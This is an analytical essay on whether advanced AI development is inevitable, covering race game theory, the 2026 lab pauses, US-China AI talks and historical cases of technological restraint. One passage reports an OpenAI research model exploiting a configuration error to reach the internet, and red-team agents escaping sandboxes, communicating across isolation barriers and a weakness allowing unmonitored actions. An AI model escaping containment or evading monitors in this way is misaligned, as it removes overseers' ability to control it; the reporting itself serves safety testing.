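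Nvidia designed its graphics processors to draw moving pictures for video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of values, need the same kind of calculation. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students trained a network on two gaming chips, and it recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals did. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this sort of luck the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the machines people already have, even if another idea is better. Without the demand for games, researchers might have waited years for cheap chips to run neural networks, and a different approach to AI might have attracted the money. But weather forecasters and physicists also wanted machines that do many calculations at once, so the wait might have been short.

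Drago stresses the choices that came later. Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Most people at OpenAI did not think ChatGPT would succeed, but the company released it anyway and set off the present investment boom. Drago concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

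The choices surely affected the timing, but "decades" is a guess. Drago supports it by pointing out that experts now expect general AI far sooner than they did in 2020. That shift shows that progress surprised them, but it is little evidence of what caused the progress. Had Google kept the transformer secret, other researchers might have found it or something that worked as well. If they had a 10% chance each year, the figure Clancy uses for important ideas, they would more likely than not have succeeded within seven years. Nobody knows the true chance, and it would have depended on how many people were looking.

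Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them at the time. Neural networks were in that position for long stretches before 2012, while most AI researchers preferred other methods. If a handful of enthusiasts had given up, the field might have lost many years. Potter is less worried. His list includes discoveries whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples across the whole list is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not separate these discoveries from the rest.

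So many well-funded teams now work on AI that if one misses an improvement, another will probably find it. The premise that inventions arrive once they become possible is therefore more reliable for the next steps in AI than it was for the early ones. But it still depends on Merton's condition that enough people keep looking, and companies and governments can stop paying for the expensive chips and large staffs that advanced AI research needs.

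## Would someone else build it anyway?

Companies and governments often defend their work on AI by saying that someone else would do it if they stopped. Amodei made this argument in January 2026. It mixes two claims. One is that if any developer stopped, the others would build the same thing almost as soon. The other is that each developer gains by racing, whatever its rivals do. Either claim could be true without the other. Ten companies might each be easy to replace and still be glad to sign an agreement to slow down. Two companies might each gain by racing, even though the technology would come much later if either gave up.

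### When one developer stops

Suppose five developers work independently on the same system, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, or about a 10% chance in any one year. Their rates add up to 0.5, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or two years. If one developer stops, the combined rate falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to two and a half years.

That half-year is an average. Four times out of five, another developer would have finished first anyway, so stopping causes no delay. One time in five, the developer that stopped would have been first, and the others need another two and a half years on average. With fewer developers, the average delay from one of them stopping is longer.

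| Developers at the start | Expected wait | Expected wait after one stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | No one is left to build it | Indefinite |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.1 years | 6 weeks |

The rates are made up, but some results hold whatever the rate. If one of five equal developers stops for good, the delay is the same as if all five worked at four-fifths of their usual rate. If one of the five only pauses, and the pause is short compared with the expected wait, the expected delay is about a fifth of the pause.

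Real developers have different rates. If a leader has a rate of 0.3 and four followers have 0.05 each, the expected wait is still two years. It grows by three years if the leader stops, but by less than three months if one follower does. "Someone else would build it" is therefore a much better excuse for a follower than for the leader.

The calculation also ignores how developers affect one another. Followers copy leaders, and a success such as ChatGPT brings money to the whole field. If the other four had been learning from the developer that stopped, their rates might fall to 0.08 each, and the expected wait would be just over three years. But if that developer's staff, customers and investors moved to the other four and raised each rate to 0.12, stopping would delay the system by only a month. All five might also be waiting for the same faster chip, in which case losing one developer would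 hardly delay the system.

If research has a constant chance of success at any given time, years of earlier work bring success no closer. If it instead takes a known amount of work, stopping the leader causes a delay equal to its lead. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could then delay the system by at most six months.

Stopping also changes who is likely to build the system first. Suppose one of the five equal developers would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and each of the others a 20% chance. The overall risk is 17%. If the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 20% and the system arrives only six months later, so a company that believes it is the careful one can argue that staying makes the world safer. The reasoning is valid, but all five companies can use it, and they can't all be more careful than the rest. It also leaves out how the company's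 own progress affects its rivals. If that progress led them to take less care over safety, raising each rival's risk from 20% to 24%, the overall risk would be just over 20%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stopped.

### Why rivals might race against their own interests

Each company in this calculation treats the others' behaviour as fixed. But the others are making the same calculation, and their combined choices determine whether anyone builds the system. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can represent this. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

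| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think competition makes advanced AI inevitable usually assume that developers are playing it.

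The assumption depends on the payoffs. Suppose the risk of an accident lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If B holds back, A then prefers to hold back too, because 3 is more than 2.5. Joint restraint becomes stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it. Joint racing is also stable, because a developer whose rival races still gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. The outcome then depends on how much each developer trusts the other to hold back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A expects 1 + 2*p* from holding back and 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so A should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds.

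If a joint race is so dangerous that each side gets less than 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. In a fourth possibility, a joint race is terrible but a lone racer still gets 4. Each developer then wants to race only if the other holds back, as in the game of chicken, and may try to look reckless to make the other hold back.

| Lone racer's payoff | Payoff to each in a joint race | A developer's best choice |
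|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2.5 | 2 | Do the same as the rival |
| 4 | 0.5 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Two people can agree on how likely an accident is and still disagree about which of these games developers are playing, because they disagree about how bad the accident would be. If an accident leaves the lone racer with 0, its probability must exceed 25% before the average payoff from racing alone falls below 3. If an accident leaves the racer with −10, a probability of just over 7% is enough. Developers act on the payoffs they believe they face, and those beliefs may be wrong.

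An accident that harms everyone also harms the developer that held back. If B is racing and might destroy them both, A gains little safety by staying out, so A should consider how much its own entry would add to the danger. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason to make an agreement but a weaker reason to hold back alone.

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also sustain an agreement, even with the original payoffs. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If its rival responds by racing from then on, it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. This works only if cheating is detected soon and one round of it isn't enough to win the whole race. If the advantages of AI are as quick and overwhelming as Barnett and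 his co-authors think, the threat of later punishment will deter nobody.

### How many racers there are and what they know

In these games a developer either races or holds back, but a real company can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

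A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Teams gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small, while skill decides most races when μ is large.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival raises the team's payoff by *se*, since the rival's AI would have worked with probability *s*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain, *se*ε/μ, equals the expected added risk, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*). At that level no team can do better by changing only its own safety, so this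 is a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
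|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, it accepts an even chance of disaster, because a close rival would overtake it if it were more careful. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is has no such reason to take a larger risk than usual.

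Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to just over 1%.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams knew almost nothing about who was ahead, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their AI systems' scores on shared tests, so they can see roughly who is ahead. In the 2013 model of an AI race, that knowledge increases the danger. But an agreement to slow down requires teams to know what precautions their rivals are taking, and the race model does not cover what happens when they can check. Armstrong and colleagues do warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries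 and agreeing on common aims.

None of the percentages is a forecast. The model has a single winner, no government and no second chance. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but real precautions sometimes help a company, for example by making a product reliable enough to sell. The model is best for seeing which changes would make a race safer, and it gives little idea of how dangerous the current race is.

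### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by employees of frontier companies, described pressure not to slow down alone, a situation something like the first payoff table. Amodei's September essay proposed a way out in three steps. It argued, as quoted in a TechRadar feature with the same title as the letter, that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make the models more reliably do what people want. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. The other two steps, slowing AI down across the United States and then worldwide, needed other people's agreement.

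Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). If they meant it, the heads of the leading American companies prefer joint restraint to a joint race. But the players have that preference in every version of the game above, including the one in which everybody races. Their support would be better evidence that they will hold back if they had also said what they would give up and how others could check.

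OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that month while it improved security, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, although OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

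OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

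The pause was probably worthwhile for those repairs alone. Its effect on the overall pace of AI development must have been tiny. If OpenAI were one of five equal developers and had stopped all its research for 11 days, the expected delay to the next big advance would be about two days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay in November would set that advance back by about eight days. Both figures are probably too high, since researchers can do other useful work while a training run is paused. If all five companies had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have been the full six weeks.

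These pauses refute the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company can stop at all, but they don't show that AI development is avoidable. OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its own security, without waiting for other companies to act, and a rival has little to gain from such a short interruption. A better test would be a pause long enough for rivals to catch up. If companies kept to such a pause, or others joined it, the prisoner's dilemma would describe the industry poorly.

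Critics have doubted the companies' motives. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that he had been leaning towards thinking the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative". A leading company might want a slowdown to keep its lead, or it might want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. It also gets credit for caution by calling for a slowdown, whether or not anyone slows down.

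However, even a selfish company would sincerely want an agreement that binds everyone, because in the payoff table both developers are better off if both hold back. It would be more suspicious if a company asked for restraint that binds only others, or opposed any means of checking its own restraint. The embedded evaluators count in Anthropic's favour, though they are a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause would be. Strand came to think that the companies' sincerity hardly mattered, because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going.

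### Washington and Beijing

Both governments at first rejected the companies' proposal. President Donald Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up quickly and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused the proposal's supporters of fearmongering, and Beijing said they were following a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion by writing in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese officials may conclude from this that the slowdown is meant to keep America ahead.

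Trump's remark implies a very high payoff for the lone racer. He also seems to see little danger in the race. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) Someone with those beliefs will choose to race whatever China does. If the beliefs are wrong, better evidence about accidents might change that choice. Politicians also disagree about the race. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman quoted by VOA, called that month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

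Yet the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

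Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The agreement appeared in no written statement, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next day Trump favoured joint safeguards and repeated that whoever wins will win, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

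So the governments are cooperating to prevent accidents and misunderstandings while they continue to race. The two are compatible, and cooperating could prevent a war that neither government wants. But it does not slow AI development, and it could make racing more attractive. If safeguards raised the payoff of a joint race from 0.5 to 2 and left the other payoffs unchanged, developers who would have held back whatever their rivals did would now race if they expected their rivals to race.

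The American argument against slowing down also depends on how far behind China is. Trump thinks China would catch up quickly, while Bessent says it is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. Both could be right, because a country with worse chips can still train good models if it uses more of them or rents better ones abroad. On 16 November the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips, which China opposed. If such controls work, America can slow down for longer without losing its lead. But Trump has also conceded that China will develop its own chips if America won't sell them, which is an argument against the controls. Their value then depends largely on how many years China needs to do so.

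In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, chip controls have two opposite effects on safety. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, meaning how unwilling each side is to see the other succeed. Controls that widen the lead make the leader more careful, but the resentment they cause increases the enmity. If the lead and the enmity both grow by half, safety doesn't change. A wider lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions, which Amodei proposed and Trump refused.

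The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The subjects that officials have announced do not include the pace of development. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article that Caixin published three days before the planned round, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This might be easier to agree on than a pause. If both countries required the same lengthy tests, both would slow down by about the same amount, and neither would have to trust the other to stop. But each would need a way to confirm that the other's laboratories were doing the tests, and a rule about releases would not stop either country from secretly training and using more powerful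 models.

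## When societies have held a technology back

The United States and China are still racing to build AI, but governments, companies and scientists have held back from other technologies that could have benefited them greatly. Past attempts at restraint can test the premise that it fails when a technology brings quick, overwhelming advantages.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists more than twenty technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

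People held back these technologies for very different reasons, so the length of the list can be misleading. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear-powered aircraft lost support partly because of their cost. Maas thinks that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few cases. But he also expects the list to be too short. People forget weapons that were planned but never built, and they tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. The record for AI has a similar gap. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that researchers mostly study AI systems already in use and see little of the earlier decisions about whether to build them.

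People can also easily overestimate how strongly economic forces drive technology forward. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin was neglected, but regulators also block valuable research on purpose. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

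The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of the harm to others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and "challenge trials", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds many more, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans, but labels them only as plausible because the group has not investigated them.

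### Eight attempts at restraint

| Technology | Expected advantage | Who held back, or held others back | Means | How long | Substitute | Who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cheap electricity, cleaner air | Italy, Germany and, in part, the United States | Bans and costly safety rules | Since the 1960s | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Nobody; France never joined in |
| Nuclear weapons | Power to deter or destroy an enemy | Most countries that considered them | Treaty, controls on suppliers, pressure, force | Since the 1960s | An ally's protection, for some | North Korea left the treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
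| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Members of the 1972 convention | Treaty without inspections | Since the 1970s | Nuclear weapons, for some | The Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA | Discoveries and new medicines | Molecular biologists | Voluntary moratorium, then safety rules | 1974–75 | Older laboratory methods | No well-known case |
| Human cloning | Unclear and decades away | Most governments and scientists | Laws and stigma | About one generation | Ordinary reproduction | No confirmed case |
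| Germline editing (changes to DNA that children inherit) | Fewer inherited diseases | Most governments and scientists | Laws and professional norms | Since the 2010s | Embryo screening, for many diseases | He Jiankui, in China |
| Strong encryption | Private messages, safe online trade | The United States, against foreign users | Export controls | 1990s | Weaker encryption | Programmers and users worldwide |
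| Industrial machinery | Cheaper goods | Britain, against its rivals | Export ban | Early 19th century | Hand labour | Smugglers |

Britain and the United States used machinery and encryption themselves while trying to keep them from other people. Barnett and his co-authors also cite the Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored printing presses in the 15th and 16th centuries, and they too wanted to control printing rather than give it up. These failures show how hard it is to keep a useful technology from others, which is a warning for anyone who relies on export controls. They are weaker evidence about whether people can agree to go without a technology that would benefit them.

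### The spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most important case because Barnett and colleagues chose them as the fair test. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. According to History News Network (2020), many people then thought further spread was likely or even inevitable because every country able to build a bomb had built one.

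Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970 and seven in 1975, based on the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Both counts include Israel, which secretly built its bomb in 1967. After India's test in 1974, the CIA said that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa went on to build them, according to the history website Bunk. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Nine countries had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

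Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them started one, and ten acquired weapons. So about two-thirds of the countries that considered nuclear weapons never acquired them, including seven that had started a programme.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, since he said this might happen "unless we are successful" in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Without those treaties, his forecast might have come true.

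Countries also had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Kincade, in research for the US Air Force, attributes part of the restraint to suppliers' refusal to sell nuclear technology, but thinks domestic politics in the countries concerned mattered at least as much. Fear of attack probably played a part too. Robison finds that the closer a country gets to a bomb, the more likely others are to attack it, and that the risk drops sharply once it has one. Some countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building their own.

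This record shows that some countries will not build an overwhelmingly powerful weapon even when they could gain from it, but it is consistent with the claim that somebody will, since nobody prevented the first bomb. The restraint may not last. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and DW (2026) reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. These signs of strain do not mean that the agreement has failed. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, criticises analysts for treating the spread of nuclear weapons as a law of history, a habit that makes each new sign of strain look like the start of a collapse.

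### Nuclear power and the case for substitutes

Opposition to nuclear power caused a self-reinforcing delay. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, local protests grew into national movements, Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

Manufacturers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total output, for example, ten doublings bring it down to 11% of the original, but three bring it down only to 51%. Nuclear plants seem to have been getting cheaper in this way until about 1970, when new rules and public opposition reduced the number of plants and small experiments. Builders then learned less, so plants stayed expensive, which became another reason not to build them.

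AI Impacts estimates that holding back a technology sometimes costs a country tens of billions of dollars a year and leads to thousands of deaths annually. These are large losses, but the money is well under 1% of American economic output. So Barnett and colleagues are probably right that nuclear power never had an overwhelming advantage over coal and gas. Much of the benefit would also have been better public health, which no company could sell. AI Impacts considers this doubt about who would have gained the biggest weakness in all three of its cases.

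However, people can create substitutes as well as find them. Drago points out that governments and investors funded renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. If restraint works when there is a good substitute, people who want to restrain a technology can start by building one. The tools for workers that Drago favours could be a substitute for AI agents, but only if they were nearly as profitable, and nobody yet knows whether they can be.

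### Cloning, Asilomar and quick rewards

Barnett and colleagues reply that the benefits of human cloning come slowly, since a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the children to grow up. They are right, but this makes cloning poor evidence for either side. Germline editing is poor evidence for the same reason. One scientist can also break a rule that most of the profession accepts, as He Jiankui did in China when he used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies. He went to prison for it. Still, Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement and the technology could make them more competitive.

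Challenge trials offered a much quicker benefit. AI Impacts estimates that they might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines, possibly because regulators and ethics boards are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. So societies can hold back a technology even when its benefits would be large and quick. But ordinary trials could substitute for challenge trials, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing two months sooner.

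Geoengineering could bring even larger benefits, which AI Impacts puts at $1–10 trillion a year, with costs of about a thousandth of that. But scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. The taboo on this research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and two years later the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. So a small scientific community can hold back a technology, though one respected member may be able to end the restraint.

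In 1974 molecular biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about creating dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules and to keep a ban on certain experiments. Like the AI companies that paused in 2026, they expected to start again, so they lost little by waiting. Asilomar is a good example of how to delay research while people write rules, but it doesn't show that scientists would give up a valuable field. It also took place before a biotechnology industry had grown up around the method.

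### Encryption and secret biological weapons

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a munition. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have scrambled phone calls but let the authorities unscramble them with stored keys. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. In the best-known case involving a developer, prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for about three years but never brought charges, although Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers.

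The American government could do very little to stop encryption software from spreading, because anyone could copy a program for nothing and send it abroad in minutes. Mathematicians had published the methods, so foreign programmers, who were not bound by American law, could write their own versions. Export controls therefore did most harm to American companies, which wanted to sell secure software abroad and lobbied against the controls. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption too. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had a similar weakness, since a smuggler could take only the designs abroad and a foreign workshop could build the machine from them.

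The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it by secretly running a large weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. AI Impacts gives the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think unethical. But the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, did not restart its own programme when it learned of the Soviet one. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could safely keep its promise while a rival cheated. A country that thought its rival was secretly building AI that would give it a decisive advantage might not feel as safe.

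### A test to apply in advance

All these cases leave room for Drago's complaint about advantages that people call decisive only in hindsight. If a country gives up the bomb, for example, a defender of inevitability can say that it never needed one, which may be true of a country under American protection. Historians could set up a fairer test as follows:

1. From records of the time, they list technologies that someone tried to hold back, including those that nobody built.
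2. Using only documents from before the outcome, they estimate how much each likely adopter expected to gain within ten years, compared with the best substitute and after allowing for the risks.
3. They call an advantage overwhelming if it passes a threshold fixed in advance, such as a tenth of a country's output or the ability to defeat any rival without the technology.
4. They check whether anyone was using the technology 20 years later, and how many of the likely adopters were.

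Suppose the premise means that restraint fails at least 95% of the time above the threshold, and the historians find ten cases above it. Even if the premise is true, there is up to a 40% chance that restraint held in at least one of them, so one success would be only weak evidence against it. Three or more successes would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of that is at most about 1%. This assumes that the cases are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same treaty or rivalry explained several of them.

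Historians would recognise the famous cases, and knowing the outcome could bias their estimates. Using obscure cases would help reduce this bias, and so would making forecasts. Researchers could estimate the advantages of geoengineering, germline editing and AI agents now, publish the figures, and check in 2046 who has adopted them. Counting adopters separately would also stop the two sides from arguing about different questions when they discuss nuclear weapons, since restraint failed to prevent the first bomb but held in most of the countries that considered building one.

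Allowing for risk could change the result for AI. Grace argues that if a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, it is as useless to them as a machine nobody wants, so they have no economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake. A fair test would therefore record developers' beliefs about the danger as well as outside experts' beliefs, because the developers' own beliefs determine how tempted they are to build it.

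### What AI has in common with these technologies

Building the most advanced AI, like building nuclear weapons, requires scarce equipment. A handful of companies make the best chips, and the data centres that hold them are large, expensive and hard to hide. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if AI development needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. However, while a half-built nuclear plant is hard to mistake for anything else, a data centre training an AI model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

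Controls on equipment can work even when research is published. Kincade notes that the testing and deployment of nuclear weapons slowed in recent decades even as nuclear knowledge became easier to get. The comparison with chips is limited, though, because physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, while better methods reduce the computing power that an AI model needs. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, and small companies could then build what only the largest can build today. Controls on chips might therefore work for years but not permanently.

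A finished AI model is more like encryption software. A thief can copy it, and once a company has published it, nobody can recall every copy. But running a large model for millions of users still takes many chips, so controls would have some force that the encryption rules never had.

AI's commercial value makes restraint even harder. Maas observes that countries more easily dropped projects that took a long time and produced nothing to sell along the way, were controlled by a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and AI Impacts expects them to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. A taboo like the one on geoengineering would also be harder to establish in AI, a large field in which many people have already built careers.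 Limits on use might slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power, because a laboratory may be able to improve its models without releasing them widely.

Restraint may also have to work better for AI than it did for nuclear technology. Halving the number of nuclear power plants would roughly halve the danger from their waste, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an agreement that stopped two-thirds of the countries interested in building such a system, as happened with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

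## How belief in inevitability affects decisions

People are also less likely to restrain a technology if they think they can't. A government that believes advanced AI will be built whatever it does has little reason to negotiate about stopping it, and if it won't negotiate, its rivals have little reason to hold back. So even a false belief that advanced AI is inevitable can make it more likely to be built.

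### How an expectation can fulfil itself

An expectation can produce its own evidence in five steps:

1. Investors and officials come to expect that a technology will arrive soon.
2. Some of them spend money on it so as to be early.
3. Rivals see the spending, fear falling behind and spend money too.
4. The combined spending speeds up the work.
5. The technology arrives, and people take this as proof that it was always going to.

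Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years if nobody invests and a 90% chance if every company does. Companies invest only if they think the chance is above 50%. If they all start out believing it is 20%, nobody invests and the true chance is 10%. If they start out believing it is 60%, they all invest and the true chance is 90%. Either way, the outcome will probably seem to confirm their initial belief. But if full investment gave only a 15% chance, believing in the technology would not be enough to produce it.

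Governments can commit themselves in a similar way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research finding that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Governments want a return on what they have invested and need to keep the promises they have made.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a self-fulfilling expectation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. No law of nature requires this trend. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines from many separate companies, and a supplier that is ready years before the others has spent its money too soon. From the early 1990s the American chip industry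 published a roadmap showing what each part of the process had to achieve, and by when, to keep the trend going. Each company could then invest expecting the others to be ready, and expecting to lose customers if it fell behind. Moore himself said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

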